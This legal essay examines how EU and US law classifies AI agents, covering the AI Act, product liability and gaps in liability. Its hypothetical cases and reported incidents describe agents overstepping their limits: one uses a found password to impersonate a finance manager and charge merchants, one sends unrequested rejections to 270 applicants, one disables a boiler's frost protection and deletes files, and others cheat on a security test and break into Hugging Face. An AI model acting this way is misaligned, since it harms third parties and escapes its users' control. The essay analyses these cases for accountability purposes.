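# How the law classifies AI agents and what obligations follow

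## What an AI agent is in law and what a legal category decides

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with little human involvement in each step. Businesses already use agents to answer customers, pay invoices, screen job applicants and write code. Sometimes an agent does harm that neither its maker nor its user instructed or intended. Laws written for people and for things fit this autonomous misbehaviour poorly.

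Lawyers can describe such an event in at least four ways: a product was defective, a business provided a service badly, a component of critical infrastructure failed, or something close to an employee overstepped its job. Each description brings its own rules on who had to prevent the harm, who pays for it, what the victim must prove and which losses the victim can recover.

### What makes a system an agent

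Companies disagree about what counts as an agent. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, according to CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a think-tank analysis of industry usage, while McKinsey's description seems to include a customer-service chatbot. Legal writers have tended to define agents by what they do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software such as databases or payment systems, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper identifies calling outside tools as the trait that separates an agent from a bare language model.

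Whether an AI system has tools also matters in law. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that when a model only produces text, a person has to interpret the text and act on it, which limits the harm. Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. An owner still had to take the money, whereas an agent with access to the payroll could have taken it directly.

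An invented case shows the difficulty. An online marketplace sells its own goods and those of small independent merchants. On Monday its support manager tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of 400 refund requests by Friday. The agent pays 340 of them without trouble. The other 60 need approval from the finance manager, who is on leave. The agent finds a password in an old support ticket, logs in as the finance manager, approves all 60 and charges them to the merchants, most of whom owed nothing. One merchant cannot pay a supplier that week and loses a contract.

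Nobody told the agent either to do this or to avoid it. The marketplace bought the agent from a software company, which had built it on a language model from an AI laboratory. Each of the three has a defence. The laboratory supplied a general model and knew nothing about refunds. The software company sold a tool for clearing queues, and the tool did clear the queue. The marketplace gave the kind of instruction managers give every day.

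Milder versions have happened. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business, and when the same system moved to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

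The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, which causes confusion. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent has some discretion, because no instruction covers everything, but that discretion is limited. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent authorized to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50. The software in the refund case never agreed to anything and has no money to pay anything back. Riedl and Desai therefore warn against equating a software agent with a human one, even though both work from incomplete instructions.

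### No category of its own

No major statute in the European Union or the United States yet gives AI agents a separate legal category. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, agents are "not a separate category of AI", according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover them.

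The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the Act's definitions, which are broad. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The refund agent easily fits this definition. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their systems. The laboratory's language model is an example. As Nannini and colleagues stress, one agent can therefore involve two regulated objects, with a different company responsible for each.

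The Act covers agents but may not fit them well, and the Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category for agents as deliberate, because lawmakers who define AI by function need not amend the definition each time engineers change the design. Gardhouse and colleagues are less comfortable. They read the Act as assuming that a system has clear boundaries when someone deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the companies involved have distinct roles, and they think agents undermine all three assumptions. The two positions are compatible, since the definition can cover the refund agent even if the duties attached to it suit other kinds of software better.

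US federal legislation on AI agents is still at the bill stage. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would set a federal framework for consumer-facing agents and require users' authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. California already has a law on one narrow point. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The statute does not decide which of these parties is liable. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, notes more generally that a court can reject autonomy as an excuse and still have to divide responsibility among several parties.

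China has come closest to addressing AI agents as a distinct category. Three government bodies issued guidelines on them in May 2026, as reported in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The guidelines are a policy document, not a statute. They define agents by their capacity for autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, and call them a form of AI "products and services", in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. That phrase doesn't settle whether an agent is a product or a service, a distinction on which much of liability law depends. More detailed rules may follow. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists a measure on agents among three regulatory developments of July 2026.

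### Duties, liability and the companies that bear them

Before anything goes wrong, the law can impose duties to test a system, document it, monitor it or report incidents, and a regulator can enforce those duties even if nobody has suffered a loss. After harm occurs, liability law determines whether the victim can make somebody pay, and a company can owe damages even if it complied with every regulation.

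Under fault-based liability, usually negligence, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless or intended the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove either. Product liability in Europe is strict, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

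Two proposals before the US Congress show why the standard of liability matters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose developers to liability unless they reasonably restrict their models' hacking skills, while a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A court would have to decide which limits were reasonable under the Hawley-Murphy bill, but not under Trahan's draft.

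Without a new statute, Americans harmed by AI will probably have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers as long as judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for judging this. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, but a claim that a deployer or integrator was careless still falls under each country's own law. Petruta Pirvan, in an analysis for the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, attributes this split partly to the EU's decision in 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

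Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong that another committed. An employer is typically liable for an employee's wrongs at work, even if the employer hired and supervised carefully. The doctrine normally applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and it is far from obvious whether software can commit one.

The rules also distinguish companies by role. A developer builds the model or the agent. The AI Act calls this company a "provider", and its definition also requires the company to supply the system or model, or put the system into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an agent under its own authority, though the Act excludes purely personal use. In the refund case, the laboratory and the software company are developers and the marketplace is the deployer. The laboratory understands the model best, while the marketplace best understands its refund desk. Gardhouse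 and colleagues argue that a model's maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone has connected the model to particular tools.

Most EU product duties start when a system or model is placed on the market, meaning that it is first supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Some of the heaviest duties also depend on the intended purpose, which is the use the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A developer therefore has some influence over which duties it bears, and the developer of an agent with many possible uses has more choice than most in how to describe its purpose.

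### Four ways to classify the same agent

If a court or regulator treats the agent as a product, the companies that made and supplied it have to make it safe before they sell it and pay compensation if a defect causes harm.

If the agent is classified as part of a service, the legal focus shifts to the business that uses it to serve other people. In the refund case, the merchants would then ask whether the marketplace took reasonable care in setting up the agent, limiting its access and monitoring its actions.

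Critical infrastructure covers systems a society depends on, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks. The operator has to secure the whole system, including any AI agents in it. An agent that handles refunds for a marketplace would seldom be part of critical infrastructure, but the same agent in a bank's payment system might be.

Under the quasi-employee view, a business that uses an AI agent is liable for what the agent does in the course of its work, much as it would be for an employee's actions.

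These categories can overlap, and a legal system can use more than one. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act applies alongside product liability and cybersecurity law. There is no agreement that agents need a new category, let alone legal personality, which would let an agent itself hold rights and owe debts. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) considers whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, it argues for targeted refinements instead of an overhaul. Negligence requires carelessness, not intent, so The Regulatory Review's own introduction overstates the obstacle to liability when it says that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and harm. The remaining obstacle is showing who was careless, and about what.

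Four questions make the categories comparable:

1. Whom does the category bind? It may be the laboratory, the company that assembled the agent, the deployer, or several of them at once.
2. From what moment? A duty that begins when a company first supplies a product may come too late for an agent that gets loose during the company's own tests, as OpenAI's did.
3. What must the victim prove? The answer may be a defect, carelessness, or only that the agent did the harm while working for the defendant.
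4. Which losses count? Bodily injury and damaged property usually do. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from either, often does not, and it is the only kind of loss the merchants suffered.

### Where nobody answers for the harm

A gap exists when nobody had a duty to prevent the harm, nobody is liable for it, or the victim cannot prove the claim or collect damages. These failures have different causes, so a reform that fixes one may not fix the others.

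Rules leave a gap in duty when they start too late or cover the wrong uses. For example, if the software company had tested the refund agent on live accounts before selling it, a duty that begins at the first sale would not yet have applied.

The gap in liability is starker, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc notes, and intent is hard to attribute to software. If a human clerk had knowingly used the finance manager's password to move the merchants' money, a prosecutor would have had a straightforward case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in October 2026 that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person and yet "no one could be liable under current law". His warning does not establish that civil claims will fail, and negligence law may cover some of these cases. In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who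 Answers?* (2026) still described "essential legal liability gaps", especially for the developers of models.

Victims with a valid legal claim may still be unable to prove it or collect damages. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described to Farrar an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no one can easily reconstruct who or what made any decision. A policy brief from the think tank interface adds that agents' unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. Even a merchant who proves the case may find that the software company has neither assets nor insurance.

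A gap may be deliberate. Courts have long been wary of compensating pure economic loss because one mistake can cost many people money and could expose the defendant to unlimited claims. The merchant who lost the contract may go uncompensated for that reason alone, even if everyone agrees on what the agent did and who should have stopped it.

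## The agent as a regulated product under the EU AI Act

Someone who loses money because of an AI agent may never get it back, which is a reason to have rules that apply before the agent causes harm. The EU already makes manufacturers of machinery, lifts and medical devices assess their products before selling them, and the AI Act extends that approach to AI. For the riskiest systems, the developer must check the system against legal requirements, document the result, attach a CE mark and keep monitoring the product once customers have it.

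One argument for regulating agents as products is that victims often lack the information to protect themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action, which makes it hard to detect unfair treatment of, say, a job applicant. Applicants who don't know they have a claim won't sue. Another argument is efficiency, since one agent may serve thousands of businesses. Hacker and Holweg (2026) note in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that dealing with a shared risk once, at its source, is more efficient than leaving it to every customer.

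Product regulation works best when the manufacturer knows what the product is for. It is much harder to describe the purpose of an agent that can use any software on an office computer than the purpose of a lift, and most disputes about agents and the AI Act start with this difficulty.

### System or model

Suppose an engineering company with 200 employees buys an office agent to handle email, calendars and documents. The vendor built the agent on a language model from an AI laboratory. One Monday the HR manager, who has 300 applications for two jobs, tells the agent to sort out the recruitment inbox by Thursday. The agent scores every applicant, books interviews with 30 of them and emails rejections to the other 270, although nobody asked it to reject anyone.

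The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Hacker and Holweg describe a model as a mathematical function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ stands for the numbers set during training. A model in this sense has no user interface and no access to a user's email. A system combines the model with the other components needed to use it. Under the Act, a company can place either one on the market, but only a system can have a deployer.

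The office agent is a system built on the laboratory's model, and a company that makes both the model and the system has the duties that apply to each. The agent probably also counts as a "general-purpose AI system" under Article 3(66), because it could serve many purposes even if the engineering company uses it for only a few. Hacker and Holweg think this label matters little, since the Act attaches no materially different duties to it.

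National authorities generally enforce the rules on systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices. The European Commission considers two of them particularly relevant to agents: harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, under Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Both bans apply whatever purpose the developer states for the agent. An AI sales agent that learned to frighten pensioners into buying insurance could put its developer and deployer in breach, even if nobody had told it to.

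Hacker and Holweg argue that these two bans, and the ban on social scoring, apply to any system that is generally capable of the prohibited behaviour. That seems too broad. Article 5(1)(a), as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a system that deploys manipulative techniques and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Most capable language models could manipulate somebody, so a ban on the capability alone would cover them.

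For other bans, the purpose matters more. Hacker and Holweg interpret the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces to mean that a developer breaches it only by designing a system for that purpose, while a deployer breaches it by using a system that way. If the office agent also watched recorded interviews to judge how nervous the candidates were, the engineering company would probably be the one in breach.

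The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer can breach it without intending such output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. This wording would suit autonomous misbehaviour rather well because it depends on what the system foreseeably does, whereas the high-risk rules depend mainly on what the developer says the system is for.

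### High risk by intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU laws listed in Annex I require a third party to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and employment. Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen CVs under point 4(a) of Annex III. Having a recruiter approve every rejection would not change this classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding which systems are high-risk.

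So screening applicants is a high-risk use. It is less clear whether this agent is a high-risk system, because the vendor sold it for email, calendars and documents.

DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that a multi-purpose assistant is not automatically high-risk, because the user decides what it is for. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the developer's own description determines the intended purpose. Hacker and Holweg offer a better argument for a similar conclusion. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and they argue that this rule would be redundant if every general-purpose system were already high-risk.

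The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes the excluded use. A vendor that promises an agent for all office work would therefore be selling a high-risk system unless it ruled out recruitment in every document.

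The Commission's reading seems closer to the text of Article 3(12), and Hacker and Holweg's objection does not defeat it, because Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to systems whose developers had excluded high-risk uses. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, suggests that the draft could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category. That overstates the draft's effect, since the category applies to systems rather than models and developers can exclude high-risk uses.

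If the office agent is high-risk, its developer must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9)
- use relevant and representative data for training and testing (Article 10)
- write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logs (Article 12)
- give deployers clear instructions (Article 13)
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14)
- make it accurate, robust and secure (Article 15)
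- run a quality management system (Article 17) and complete a conformity assessment (Article 43)
- monitor the system after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73)

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep the logs. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27).

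Article 9 would have required the vendor to consider, before selling the office agent, that it might send rejections nobody had approved. Article 14 should have given the HR manager a way to stop the agent after the first few rejections, and the logs would help show how each applicant got a score.

The reporting duty is narrower and covers only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the office agent had discriminated against women, the vendor would probably have to report it. In the refund case from the previous section, the merchants lost money, which may not count as harm to property. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk anyway. Nannini and colleagues list agents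 that process refunds under the transparency rules, and treat them as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. Article 111(2) also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. If the office agent rejected its 270 applicants in spring 2027, nobody would breach a high-risk duty.

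### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 50(1), the developer must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. Hacker and Holweg read "directly" narrowly. If an agent books a table through an automated reservation system, there is nobody to inform. They think the agent can even email the restaurant without disclosing that it is an AI, because the recipient reads the output without interacting with the system. By the same logic, the office agent could reject applicants by email without disclosing that it is an AI, but it would have to disclose this if it interviewed them by chat.

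Article 50(2) requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company whose agents compile a market newsletter overnight and send it out before anyone has read it.

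Article 4 also requires developers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. Under the amended Article, they need not guarantee any particular level. For the refund agent, the AI Act adds little beyond Articles 4, 5 and 50, none of which would have required the marketplace to limit what the agent could do with a password.

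### Models with systemic risk

The laboratory's duties depend on the model, not on what the engineering company does with the agent. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

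Some models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which is large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread along the supply chain. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive under Annex XIII, point (e). The stricter rules could therefore apply to a laboratory that trains a fairly small model that is unusually good at operating software. Article 55 would then require the laboratory to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

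A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail, and its risk assessment covers a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a developer has to assign four roles within its organisation: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament notes, because only harmonised standards do that and the Commission has not yet requested any for models.

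The office agent's vendor would normally have none of these duties. Hacker and Holweg cite Commission guidelines and legal commentary suggesting that a company does not become the developer of the underlying model by adding tools, instructions or coordination between agents, but might if it retrains the model using roughly a third of the original training compute. Yet an agent needs tools and permissions to send 270 rejections.

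The main dates after the omnibus are as follows.

| Rules | Who has the duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions (Article 5) | Developers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| New prohibitions on sexual imagery (Article 5) | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk (Articles 51–56) | Model developers | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
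| Transparency (Article 50) | Developers and deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | Developers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

### How responsibility moves along the supply chain

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the HR manager had explicitly told the office agent to rank the applicants, and the vendor had properly excluded recruitment, the engineering company would have changed the agent's purpose. It would then need its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

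A company that buys office software would struggle to do this because it has no access to the model's training data and can't show that the data were representative. Article 25(2) requires the original developer to cooperate with the new one, but Hacker and Holweg report that negotiators removed the makers of general-purpose models from this duty, and propose including them again. The duty also doesn't apply if the original developer clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. By excluding recruitment, the vendor would therefore avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help its customer comply with them.

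In the example, however, the HR manager only asked the agent to sort out the inbox. A regulator could argue that giving an agent a recruitment inbox implies letting it screen applicants. The company could answer that it expected the agent to create folders and calendar entries. If that answer succeeds and the vendor's exclusion holds, the agent has moved into a high-risk use, but no one has changed its purpose under Article 25(1)(c). The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers interactions with other systems, but it is mainly used to assess the risks of systems that are already high-risk. *Boiling the Frog* uses a similar recruitment example to argue that "someone must be a high-risk AI provider", and that it must be the agent's provider. Neither conclusion is certain on the current text, and an agent that takes on a new task by itself could leave no one with the duties of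 a high-risk provider.

If a doctor uses a general chatbot for diagnosis, the chatbot may not be a medical device, because EU case law makes that status depend on the manufacturer's intention. If it isn't a medical device, it needs no third-party assessment as one, so Article 6(1) doesn't seem to apply. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 should override this and treat the doctor as the developer of a high-risk system. They would prefer an amendment that says so, which suggests that the current wording leaves this uncertain. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

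### When a changing agent becomes a modified product

After an agent is sold, the vendor may replace the underlying model, the customer may connect new tools, and the agent itself may store memories that affect how it handles later tasks. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose covered by that assessment. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment, and if an outside party made the change, that party takes over the developer's duties. For a system that keeps learning, Article 43(4) lets the developer specify the permitted changes in advance.

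Suppose the vendor sells a version of the office agent for recruitment, and the agent remembers which candidates the engineering company hired. After six months it favours graduates of one university. This change is not a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment described this kind of learning and set limits that the agent stayed within. Otherwise, it probably is one if the agent no longer meets the requirements on bias or accuracy. It is harder to say who made the modification, but responsibility most likely stays with the vendor, because Article 25 refers to a party that makes a modification and the engineering company merely used the product as sold.

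The vendor may not notice the change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They advise developers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also recommend enforcing access limits outside the language model, so that the limits still apply if the model doesn't follow them.

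A single act of misbehaviour is not a modification. When the refund agent logged in as the finance manager, it was still the same product as on Monday morning. It then matters whether the developer had managed the risk properly before the sale, which Article 9 requires only for high-risk systems.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. It applies to ordinary products, with stricter assessment for some important and critical ones, so an office agent doesn't need a high-risk purpose to be covered. The law firm Steptoe summarises the duties, which fall mainly on the manufacturer, as secure design, vulnerability management and security throughout the product's life.

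Most obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

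Many agents run on the developer's servers, and it isn't always clear whether these are products or online services. Software that customers install is easier to classify. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 addresses remote data processing, support periods and the Cyber Resilience Act's own concept of substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg accept that agents sold as products can fall within the law, and Nannini and colleagues add that it may apply when a coding agent's output goes into digital products.

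In the refund case, the secure-design rules might well have required the vendor to stop the agent from using passwords it came across. But the reporting rules are aimed mainly at attackers who exploit a flaw, and they do not clearly cover an agent that uses a valid password to finish its task.

### Objections to treating agents as products

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system having a purpose, and a general agent may not have one in any useful sense. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge this difficulty and describe the rules for general-purpose models as a late addition to a law built around intended purposes. They give the example of a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world, which neither set of rules handles well. The agent could do enormous damage, but it matches none of the high-risk uses, and the company that assembled it probably has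 no duties as a model developer.

They consider whether such "base agents" should have their own rules, modelled on those for general-purpose models. The argument for such rules is that tools, memory and permissions create risks that the model alone does not, and that one developer could address those risks for thousands of customers. They argue against the rules on the grounds that most of the danger originates in the model, which Article 55 already covers if the model poses systemic risk, and that more duties would burden the many small companies that build agents. They saw no major urgency for reform in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, however, so it is a weak argument for new rules on finished products.

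Gardhouse and colleagues focus on the assumption that a system stays much the same after deployment. They find the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to agents. Robustness is the most relevant of the three, but it is hard to achieve in practice. An agent can complete each step correctly and still do something its user would never have approved. They also doubt that human oversight can work as the Act intends when companies buy software so that people don't have to watch it.

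Hacker and Holweg partly agree. A person can't follow an agent in real time when it makes quick decisions across many tasks, and logging every step could use a great deal of storage and energy. They propose minimum intervals for human review, a defined scope for each review and written records of the results. This would be more realistic than continuous supervision, but a weekly review would have come too late to help the applicants the office agent rejected on Tuesday.

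Security is another weak point. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that companies building agents face only general cybersecurity requirements, and that the attacks the Act names don't include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. The omission may matter less than it appears, because the general duty in Article 15 is broad enough to cover attacks the Act doesn't name, although that duty applies only to high-risk systems.

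The law may be right to keep a recruitment agent off the market if its developer can't say how it will behave in six months. If an agent's changing behaviour makes compliance difficult, that is not by itself a fault in the rules. Hacker and Holweg argue similarly that the risks of agents are not generally different in kind from those of other AI, and that greater autonomy should mean a higher standard of proof.

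That answer does not cover agents outside the high-risk category. The Commission must review Annex III's list of particular high-risk uses every year under Article 112(1) and can add new ones, but much of the harm an agent could do would come from a use that nobody had thought to list.

The Act also does not give victims a right to compensation. The 270 applicants could complain to a market surveillance authority and, once the high-risk rules apply, might be entitled to an explanation of the decision. They would have to base any claim for money on other law.

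## The agent as a defective product under liability law

Product liability law gives some victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It could help someone whose home an agent floods, but not the 270 rejected applicants, because it does not cover the loss of a chance at a job.

The classic argument for strict liability comes from Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which the Supreme Court of California upheld an award to a waitress after a bottle exploded in her hand. Traynor thought the company should be liable whether or not it had been negligent. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public can't. The injured person usually can't find out what went wrong at the factory. The cost of an injury can also ruin one person, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread it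 among its customers.

Supporters of product liability for AI make much the same case. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states to adopt. Its findings state that leading developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. They also state that these developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to business customers, who have limited ability to test the model. A company with many subscribers can also spread the cost of damage easily. If an agent did €20,000 of damage in one home out of every 100,000 each year, its developer could cover the bill by charging each household 20 cents more a year.

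Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports a disagreement between two members of the European Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying that people call such a charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats an agent much as it treats the charger. Van Sparrentak wants a further act that would also cover testing and development, after the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

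### Products, components and manufacturers

Suppose a piano teacher who works from home subscribes to a household agent. The vendor built it on an AI laboratory's language model, sells it under its own brand and runs it on remote servers. In January the teacher goes away for two weeks and tells the agent to keep the bills down. The agent notices that the boiler burns gas every night to stop the pipes from freezing, and switches this function off. A pipe bursts and ruins the floor and the piano. To avoid paying for more online storage, the agent also deletes 9,000 files, including family photographs and recordings the teacher uses in lessons.

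Such a case falls under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which replaces a directive from 1985. Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, help courts interpret the articles but do not bind them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet as a subscription. The teacher's agent therefore qualifies as a product, although it might be harder to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act.

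Information is not a product, and recital 13 gives the content of e-books as an example. This could make it harder for people harmed by chatbots to claim. If a chatbot had told the teacher to switch off the frost protection, the vendor could argue that she was complaining about information. That argument would be much weaker if an agent had operated the boiler itself, because under the same recital software can cause damage "through its execution".

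Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it. The vendor is a manufacturer on more than one ground. The laboratory may also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The teacher could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it. But the laboratory has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design, such as the decision to connect the model to a boiler without any limits.

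The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the vendor had built the agent on a free and open-source model from volunteers, the vendor, not the volunteers, would be liable for any defect in the model.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can sue a fulfilment service, a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. These fallbacks suit physical goods better than AI agents, which don't need to be stored or shipped, so a teacher who subscribes to an agent directly from an American start-up may have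 no one in the EU to sue.

A business that merely uses an agent is not its manufacturer. It becomes one if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service.

### The test of defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it falls short of a legal safety requirement or of the safety that the public at large may expect. Neither the teacher's own hopes nor the vendor's private opinion decides what the public may expect. The test concerns safety rather than performance, so it covers an agent that lets pipes freeze but not one that merely finds a poor electricity tariff.

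The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the vendor presented the agent, how people would foreseeably use it and which other products it would foreseeably work with. A household agent might work with a boiler, for example. A warning in the terms of service that the agent "may take unexpected actions" would not help the vendor much, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

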